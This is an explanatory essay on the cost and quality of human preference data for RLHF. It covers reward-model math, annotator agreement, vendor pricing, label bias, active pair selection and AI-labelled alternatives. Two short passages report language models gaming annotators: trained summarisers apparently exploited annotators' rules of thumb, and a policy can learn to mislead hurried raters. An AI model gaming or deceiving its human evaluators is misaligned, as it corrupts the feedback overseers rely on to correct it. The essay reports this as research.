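# The cost-quality tradeoff in collecting human feedback for RLHF

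## What the tradeoff is and how to count what a budget buys

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. People compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Its standard form goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and by 2023 developers had applied it to GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. The judgments cost money, so a developer has to decide how many to buy, from whom, and about which answers. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued that every such purchase involves a tradeoff, which they classed as a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

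### From a comparison to a trained model

The first step is to collect feedback, usually as preference pairs. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one of which is marked as better by an annotator (a person who judges model answers for training data). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgments. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. This judgment is a label, and it doesn't record the reason for the choice, which could be correctness, caution or length.

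In the second step the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a numerical score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that annotators choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, so the South African label raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction, so comparisons can't be used to determine whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

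The third step trains the policy, which is the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the starting model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same labels but merges the second and third steps by training the policy directly on the preference pairs.

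### The claim and its weak points

Casper and colleagues write that "there is an inherent cost/quality tradeoff when collecting human feedback." More good labels would help with many of RLHF's problems, but resources for collecting data are always limited, so developers have to choose. For example, long conversations take more effort to judge. A developer can leave them out, or include them and accept less efficient or poorer feedback, but either way RLHF will tend to work less well in long conversations. Casper and colleagues add that cost pressure will push companies to cut corners, for instance by taking free data from the users of their products, which may contain bias or even deliberate sabotage.

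"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes the cost-quality tradeoff as fundamental, meaning that the problem is so substantial that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. It classes the other problems it surveys as tractable. A one-line defense in an appendix says the tradeoff is unavoidable in practice because diverse and high-quality examples require more effort. The paper calls the distinction between the two classes soft, and its treatment of careless annotator mistakes shows how soft it is. It counts these mistakes as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even though nobody can eliminate them. The same is true of the cost-quality tradeoff, which cheaper or more careful labelling can ease but nothing can eliminate, so by this standard it could have gone into either class.

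A more serious problem is that the argument isn't specific to RLHF. Its only premises are that budgets are finite and that better examples take more effort, and both also hold for a census or the marking of school exams. They hold for the obvious alternatives to RLHF too. A developer who stopped collecting comparisons and paid experts to write example answers would still have to choose between more answers and better ones. Switching from RLHF to another method therefore avoids the tradeoff only if the new method uses no paid human work. The claim is about RLHF in particular only if something makes the tradeoff worse there than elsewhere.

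One plausible difficulty in buying preference data is that developers can hardly check its quality. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that most other late-stage training has some notion of a correct result, such as a mathematical answer or a passing software test, while developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems. A developer can cheaply check purchased solutions to equations, but checking a purchased preference mostly requires buying another one.

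The other is that labels become outdated as training changes the policy. The policy begins to write answers unlike those that annotators compared, and the reward model is least accurate on these. According to Casper and colleagues, the usual remedy is to collect new labels after a certain amount of training, so the budget must cover several rounds of labeling. Doing this too often wastes information in the existing labels, while doing it too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable. The survey lists this problem as tractable, separate from the limitation it calls fundamental, even though it names the joint training of reward model and policy as one of the few sources of difficulty that are "rather unique to RLHF".

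Even if the claim is entirely true, it doesn't establish how steep the tradeoff is. The tradeoff could be unavoidable but too small to matter. Counting what a budget buys helps determine how much it matters.

### What the money buys

Let B be the budget, c the price of a label and k the number of labels that the developer buys for each pair. The number of preference pairs is then

N = B / (kc)

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) lists a price of $0.67 for a human label and about $0.001 for a GPT-4o label. Lambert says a typical contract for human data is worth about $500,000. At $0.67 per label, that would buy roughly 746,000 pairs with one label each, or 249,000 pairs with three. Both figures are upper limits, because Lambert says buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want.

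The price also depends on how long a pair takes to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset with fewer than 20 trained annotators, each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At a constant hourly wage, a budget that covers 300,000 ten-second comparisons covers only 10,000 five-minute ones, so collecting comparisons of long conversations can sharply reduce the number a budget buys.

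N counts pairs, however, and says nothing of how much each one teaches. For that one needs the chance that a label is right, which nobody observes directly. What developers do observe is the agreement rate, or how often two judges choose the same answer in a preference pair. Casper and colleagues cite rates from 63% to 77% in three earlier projects. Agreement measures consistency and not correctness, but under two assumptions one can be converted into the other. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that two annotators err independently, each being right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

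agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 63% implies a p of about 0.755, and 77% implies about 0.867. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a label carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A label carries 0 bits if the annotator guesses at random and 1 bit if the annotator is always right.

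| | Agreement rate | Chance of being right | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, weaker annotator | 63% | 0.755 | 0.20 bits |
| One label, better annotator | 77% | 0.867 | 0.43 bits |
| Majority of three weaker labels | | 0.849 | 0.39 bits |

The better annotator is therefore worth about 2.2 times the weaker one's price. If the weaker one charges $0.67, the developer should be willing to pay the better one up to about $1.47.

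*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) leads to nearly the same figure by a quite different method. It studies a version of DPO that corrects for random flips in the labels, and proves that the trained policy's shortfall is at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where ε is the share of flipped labels, d the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To hold that bound fixed, n must grow with the square of 1/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.245 for the weaker annotator and 0.133 for the better one, the weaker annotator has to supply about 2.1 times as many labels. The match is only a rough check, because the proof gives an upper bound in a simplified model, but it suggests that the figure does not come only from measuring in bits.

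The last row of the table helps in choosing k. A majority vote of three weaker labels on one pair is right about 85% of the time, slightly less often than a single label from the better annotator, and costs three times as much as one weaker label. Using the three labels on three different pairs gives more information, 0.59 bits in total. This assumes that new pairs cost almost nothing, which is reasonable when a language model writes both answers.

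Experiments outside RLHF mostly support the same conclusion. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget on training a classifier. Their algorithm estimates each worker's reliability from disagreements with the model in training. They showed that, with this algorithm, one label per example is best once workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Only the better annotator in the table is that accurate, but in their image-recognition experiments single labels also won at much lower accuracy, including in a test with 35,000 annotations from real crowd-workers. The advantage depends on estimating who is reliable. In one of their simulations, a more conventional algorithm did better with five labels per image than with one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) has a similar finding for datasets in which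 several people label the emotion in a dialogue. On one of them, the first additional vote on an item cut the prediction loss by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by only 0.221. In all 15 settings, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it, and the difference was significant in 14.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on how much training can improve the policy's true reward. The limit grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the distance that training may move the policy from its starting point. If distance is not the constraint, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by about 12%. The same form holds when labels are noisy. They tested the formula by training small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons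 labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

This evidence suggests that a developer who cuts the number of labels by 90% loses rather little quality. But in these experiments the large model's scores were the truth by definition, so its labels could contain random error but not the systematic error that human labels can have.

### Noise, bias and pairs with no right answer

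Noise is random error that averages out over many labels, while bias is shared error that more labels do not remove. The worked example contains only noise, and for noise its optimistic estimate is largely justified. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models on a public dataset after randomly swapping a share of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy on preference pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, one of the models still scored above 61%, where guessing would give 50%. But the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. This kind of noise therefore makes a reward model less decisive well before it greatly reduces accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will hardly notice the damage.

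The example assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and bias violates that assumption. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, who may, for instance, come to prefer evasive answers when asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints. Suppose that every annotator chooses the same wrong answer on one pair in ten, and that the weaker annotators behave as before on the rest. The agreement rate rises from 63% to about 67%. The formula would now put p at 0.79, but p has actually fallen to 0.68. No number of extra labels can raise the accuracy of the majority verdict above 90%. A developer who pays according to agreement rate would therefore pay more for less accurate labels.

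More data does not make up for poor data either. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small initial set and saw almost no gain. Performance kept improving when the team added curated pairs instead, so the flat returns that Aouad and colleagues describe probably do not explain the result. The test does not separate bias from other defects, but it shows that N is a poor measure of what a budget has bought.

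The other assumption, that every pair has a better answer, often fails. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found substantial disagreement over which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements they sampled involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, and neither choice is a mistake. A majority vote on such a pair records which taste is more common among the annotators. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these data favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

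The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the annotators were careless or the pairs were close. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the score gap by a number β for the annotator's reliability. The prediction depends only on the product, so a careless annotator on clear-cut pairs and a careful one on close pairs can produce the same 63% agreement rate. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), most reward-model training relies on the assumption that labels follow the idealised formula, often without anyone noticing. Under that formula, even perfectly careful annotators disagree, because each label is a random draw.

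Close pairs may even be the better ones to buy, because a comparison gives the most information about the reward model's scores when its outcome is uncertain. That information is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.02 for a pair on which 98 of 100 annotators agree. A pair such as Zuma against Ramaphosa raises the agreement rate but may add very little information for training the reward model.

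Where disagreement reflects real differences between people, the budget has to cover a range of people as well as a range of prompts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million samples, whereas current projects typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 from similar annotators. Their figure for current practice looks low, since a single contract of the size Lambert describes could buy some 700,000 labels. At $0.67 each, their target would cost between $6.7 million and $67 million, which is expensive but which a large company could afford. They argue that making a model both closely representative and highly robust is impossible because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of context that preferences depend on.

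## Choosing, paying and checking human annotators

### Buying labels

Many developers buy human labels from a company that recruits and manages the annotators. In a book on RLHF, Lambert describes what a contract of about $500,000 involves. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions that set out priorities and corner cases. Labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers discard much of the early batches because the first weeks are for calibration. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. An inexperienced team may not see this improvement, and then spends the last weeks collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

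The waste raises the real price of a label. A buyer who discards half of the first two batches out of six loses a sixth of the money, so a $0.67 label in effect costs $0.80. Timing adds to the expense. Vendors have more demand than annotators, so they favour large or well-known customers and book people for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Buyers can't stockpile labels, because labels are most useful on answers from the current family of models. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model.

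### Who judges, and at what price

Early chatbots depended on thousands of people who wrote and scored answers for vendors such as Scale AI. By 2026 vendors were recruiting professionals. In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that listings at Mercor, one of the largest vendors, ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor put its average at $86. By October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Over the same period, Mercor's daily payments to contractors rose from about $2 million to the more than $4 million reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

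*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), attributes the change to developers' worry that progress would level off. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Software was the exception, since a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies therefore started paying professionals to write comparable tests for work such as financial analysis and advertising, using detailed criteria for a good answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing these criteria to designing a bar exam.

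Much of this money therefore pays for something other than preference pairs, but the rates show what an expert's time costs. At $86 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs about $7, so $500,000 buys roughly 70,000 comparisons before the vendor's margin. At $400 an hour, the same budget buys 15,000.

An expert is hardly ever worth the extra cost on easy material. By the measure of information used earlier, a label from someone who is always right carries only about five times as much information as a label from someone who is right 75.5% of the time. A lawyer at $400 an hour costs 20 times as much as a generalist at $20, so the generalist is the better buy if both work at the same speed. The expert becomes the better buy when the generalist can barely judge the answers. A person who is right 55% of the time supplies 0.007 bits per label, and an expert who is right 86.7% of the time supplies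 60 times that. It therefore makes sense for demand to move to professionals as models take on professional work, though there is little sense in having them label everything.

### Training and managing annotators

Two summarisation projects at OpenAI suggest that much depends on what happens after hiring. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues bought about 60,000 comparisons from Scale AI and used them in training as they came in. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Annotators scored these summaries well, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb the annotators relied on.

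Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, wrote that annotators in the earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers themselves thought fairly poor. They bought a similar number of comparisons, about 65,000, but managed the annotators differently. They gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback and kept measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. They also collected labels in large batches and retrained the model between batches. Annotators ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples.

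The second project also used larger models, so better management can't explain all of the improvement. The project was also expensive. Stiennon and colleagues reported thousands of hours of annotator time and a large amount of researcher time, and the price of a label doesn't include the researcher time.

Their 77% is at the top of the range that Casper and colleagues collected. The lowest figure, 63%, comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), which compared crowdworkers' choices with researchers' choices and did not filter the crowdworkers by agreement. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) instead measured agreement among annotators, which was about 73% for those who supplied OpenAI's training data and 77% for a separate group who did not.

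These figures come from different people doing different tasks. Short summaries are easier to compare than open-ended conversations, so some of the gap between 63% and 77% must come from the material, and a buyer who used Stiennon's methods on conversations shouldn't expect to reach 77%. The researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, so pushing annotators' agreement much higher than that would mostly teach them one researcher's taste.

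Screening annotators for agreement with researchers has a similar drawback. It removes careless annotators, but it also removes careful ones who see things differently and keeps those who share the researchers' blind spots. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers, which suggests a selection effect in the data. About half of those annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34.

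There is little newer public evidence on these questions. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference from 2025. But Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

Reporters describe a current market quite different from Stiennon's chat room. The 凤凰网 feature follows a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a project with several hundred others, and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next job was assessing conversations between a chatbot and its users, and the introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. This is one person's account and may not be typical. Still, a buyer who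 spends the first weeks of a contract calibrating annotators loses the benefit of that work whenever the workforce turns over.

The method of payment matters as well as the amount. Casper and colleagues note that annotators often earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards them for cutting corners, and a policy can learn to mislead annotators who hurry. They also cite evidence that people doing this kind of work increasingly use chatbots to do it for them. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but slow work then costs the buyer more.

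### Errors that time doesn't fix

Annotators miss many errors even when they aren't rushed. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people had unlimited time to look for errors in summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical ones. Showing them criticisms written by a model helped them find about 50% more flaws, so they already had the information they needed to find those flaws.

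If most annotators overlook the same mistake, that is bias, and neither measuring agreement nor buying more labels will expose it.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many labels are neither right nor wrong, because the annotator has no preference to report. RLHF assumes that people hold preferences about a model's answers and that the labelling task captures them. Survey research casts doubt on both assumptions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, many of the answers were close to random. Later work showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

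Collecting more labels helps average out noise, but it doesn't help when annotators have no existing view. The average then has no underlying view to converge on, and if annotators form one from the wording, the average reflects the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments by the same annotator in PRISM, a dataset in which people score answers on a scale up to 100. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected one constructed on the spot.

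Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Annotators rated three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, and in 17% of cases an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another 0. Annotators who were more inconsistent than average also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here the inconsistency would make a model more permissive, and adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

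The 25 cases are a share of the inconsistencies, not of all labels, so they don't show that most annotation is empty. Both datasets also record scores, while RLHF mostly uses comparisons. In PRISM, people score several models' answers side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably get a 50 next to a warmer one and a 100 next to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct, and that stable preferences probably support many judgments where one answer is clearly better.

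The link between inconsistency and permissiveness may come partly from how annotators use the scoring scale, because an annotator who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 will look very consistent and very strict. Also, when an annotator reverses a verdict, the new verdict is not necessarily better than the original.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which weakens the objection that the annotators simply weren't paying attention. They also argue that a more elaborate statistical model, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability, would not be enough, because a developer should discard an empty label but respond to a constructed preference by improving the question. This seems right, although they leave open whether treating the two cases differently would improve a trained model.

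The argument is most convincing for trivial prompts and contested moral questions, and least convincing where one answer is plainly better. It also implies that screening annotators won't help buyers much, because annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Changing the task is more promising, since adding a "don't know" option to surveys greatly changes the answers. According to Lambert, some labelling projects instead use a scale with an even number of points, which forces annotators to pick a side even when they have no preference.

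### How many labels for each pair

If the only problem is noise, a single label on each of many pairs is usually the best use of a budget. Checking for empty labels is a reason to label a few pairs twice. A second label from another annotator measures agreement, while relabeling by the same annotator some days later shows whether the first label was stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having the same annotator relabel a small subset. In a $500,000 contract at $0.67 a label, repeating one pair in a hundred would cost about $5,000, which is little compared with what buyers already lose on early batches.

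A buyer can also direct extra labels to the items that need them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* describes a rule that assigns the next label to the item with the largest expected gain. The rule is optimal if each further label on an item is expected to help less than the one before. On two sets of emotion labels, such policies achieved 83% to 93% of the improvement possible in hindsight from the same information. On a third set they achieved none, because nothing in the data predicted which items would benefit.

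### Choosing which pairs to label

The buyer's remaining choice is which answers to show annotators, and the reported savings from this are much larger. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF on 200,000. They started from Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

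In the ordinary version, the starting model writes every answer, and annotators label all the pairs before any training begins. The new algorithm works in rounds of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, and each estimates the chance that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm requests a label only for the pair on which these estimates vary most. It uses the 64 new labels to update the reward model and the 100 networks, then uses the reward model to update the policy. The slightly better policy writes the answers for the next round.

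Looking for variation among estimates can select different pairs from looking for close ones. If all 100 estimates put the chance at 50%, their variance is zero. They agree that annotators would split evenly, and one more label would be a coin toss. If half of the estimates are 10% and half are 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label will be strong evidence against one half or the other. The formula σ(1 − σ) from the previous section treats these two pairs as equally informative because it uses only a single estimate.

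One example prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Hardly anyone could have a real preference between the first two, so selecting pairs this way should also avoid some of the empty labels that worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

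However, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated every annotator choice in this experiment. The same model produced the win rates the team used to measure success, so any errors it shares with human annotators count as correct. The simulator is far larger than the policy, which makes its choices complex, but they follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and fatigue does not affect them.

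The team also projects that a million labels would match the results of a billion under ordinary RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extrapolates from fitted curves. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the curve for ordinary RLHF extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had.

A version that updated the policy after every round but chose pairs at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF, so selection doesn't account for all of the tenfold gain. In both this version and the one with selection, performance collapsed partway through training unless a small constant was added to the training signal.

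Frequent updating fits poorly with how developers buy labels. Collecting 20,000 labels in rounds of 64 takes about 310 rounds, but a six-week contract with weekly deliveries allows only six. The developer would need annotators on call who return a batch every few hours. At $0.67 a label, avoiding 180,000 labels saves about $120,000, which might not justify the extra work. An expert comparison costs $7, so avoiding the same number saves about $1.3 million. The method is therefore most attractive for the most expensive annotators, if they agree to work on call.

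Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found a saving of similar size in a simpler simulation. They gave 100 artificial items hidden scores and tried to recover the scores from comparisons. Pairing the items that looked most evenly matched, and revising the pairings after each round, took fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. The result is weaker evidence about RLHF than the ratio suggests, because 100 items have only 4,950 possible pairs and random pairing soon repeats itself, which isn't a problem for a developer with 200,000 different prompts.

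Casper and colleagues (2023) listed uncertainty as a helpful guide to choosing examples, but warned that measures of a neural network's confidence can be unreliable. They cited Gleave and Irving (2022). *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reports that selecting pairs by the disagreement among several reward models did no better than random selection. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all came from the same starting model. The 100 estimates of Asghari and colleagues also share most of one network, but each includes a small random network that is never trained, which helps keep the estimates different where there are few labels. That was enough to make disagreement useful with simulated annotators. Real annotators, however, may be least consistent in their own choices on the pairs where the estimates disagree most.

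## Replacing human labels with AI labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure as RLHF, except that a language model, the AI judge, chooses between two answers instead of a person. An AI judge can return thousands of labels in an afternoon, so it suits the frequent, small rounds of labelling that are hard to arrange with people. In the statistical terms of Liu and colleagues, the judge's probability of preferring an answer replaces the human probability. Whether this replacement is worthwhile depends on how closely the two match and how the differences affect the trained model.

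### How an AI judge labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) used PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, as judges. They gave the model instructions on how to compare answers, then the prompt and two numbered answers, and finally an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". They then recorded the probabilities the model assigned to continuing with "1" and with "2". A label of 0.6 to 0.4 therefore indicates a weak preference, which an annotator's single choice can't show.

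AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. In one study, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position again in 56% of pairs after the two answers were swapped, nearly always the second. The largest did so in 18%, usually choosing the first. Researchers can correct for this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. When position decided the verdict, the average is close to even, so the reward model learns little from that pair.

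Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict raised its agreement with annotators by at most 1.4 percentage points. Using a larger judge raised agreement far more, from 62.7% with the smallest model to 78.0% with the largest on summaries, though this test used only pairs on which the annotators had been confident.

Repeated votes help less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, and agreement with annotators fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspected that randomness made the explanations worse. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which a judge voted 32 times on each pair. On average, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on conversations and 88% on summaries. Voting therefore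 had little noise to remove, and it could not remove any bias, which all 32 votes would share.

### Equal numbers of labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel an existing set of human preference pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a policy from the same small starting model, and asked people to judge the policies' outputs. The trained policies tended to write longer outputs, which people may favour for their length, so the researchers also estimated the results at equal length.

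| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation: win rate against starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, at equal length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: win rate against starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, at equal length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, at equal length | 91% | 78% |

The differences on summarisation and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people chose the two policies about equally often. The advantage of AI labels on harmlessness was significant.

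Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74.2% versus 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% versus 76.0% on helpfulness. The resulting policies still performed about equally well, so rejecting AI labels because of the reward model's lower accuracy would have been a mistake in this case.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label costs $0.06 and a human label costs $0.67, the same human price used in the calculations above. At these prices, labelling the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. But the experiment compared equal numbers of labels rather than equal spending, so it doesn't show what the other $56,500 could have bought.

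In one variant, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no stored labels and no reward model. This keeps labels from becoming outdated as the policy changes. People preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpfulness. For helpfulness, the judge was the starting model itself, so a model can improve using its own judgments, at least for a while.

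### Equal amounts of money

Banerjee and colleagues fixed the budget instead. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) that had not yet been trained as assistants. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for each kind of data, with an additional $13,000 level for human data.

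The human-labelled pairs came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons for summarisation. The researchers estimated the price at $1.30 a pair from a project by Ganguli and colleagues (2022), which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples.

The cheaper alternative was synthetic preference data. An 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona, wrote a short conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge model then voted 32 times on which answer was better. A pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, and judging made up about 99% of that. A single vote cost roughly $0.0003 for helpfulness and $0.0006 for summarisation, so most of the money went to votes that rarely changed the label.

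For helpfulness, $1,000 bought either 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every matched budget, synthetic data did at least as well as every human source. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending helped little or made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

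Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting level with budgets of up to $1,000. With $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, training on human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate dropped from 41% to 20% after $300 of human data. It took about $7,800 to recover and reached only 53% at $15,600.

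Combining the sources didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone, and for Llama's summaries they did worse than both, at 52% to 56%. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but a 99% split still buys 9,900 human pairs, and the remaining $130 buys enough synthetic data to achieve most of the possible improvement by itself. A shortage of either kind of data therefore can't explain the result, and the two kinds may have pulled the models in different directions.

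Lee and colleagues also found no gain from training a reward model on human and AI labels together. They suggested training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers, but neither experiment tested this.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset was potentially the cheapest human source, but it gave the worst results. It infers preferences from Reddit votes, counting a comment as preferred if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. All three models trained on it scored lower than before training, even after the researchers kept only question-and-answer forums and pairs with large score gaps. They attribute this mainly to the votes, which also reward humour and visibility, and to a lesser extent to the style of forum comments. Lee and colleagues had seen no meaningful improvement from this dataset with either human or AI labels, so the comments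 themselves are probably a large part of the problem.

### How far the result carries

An AI judge also produced the win rates in this experiment. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them between 66% and 78% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 12 points or more. The check also doesn't establish whether the judge favours answers from a model trained on another AI judge's labels.

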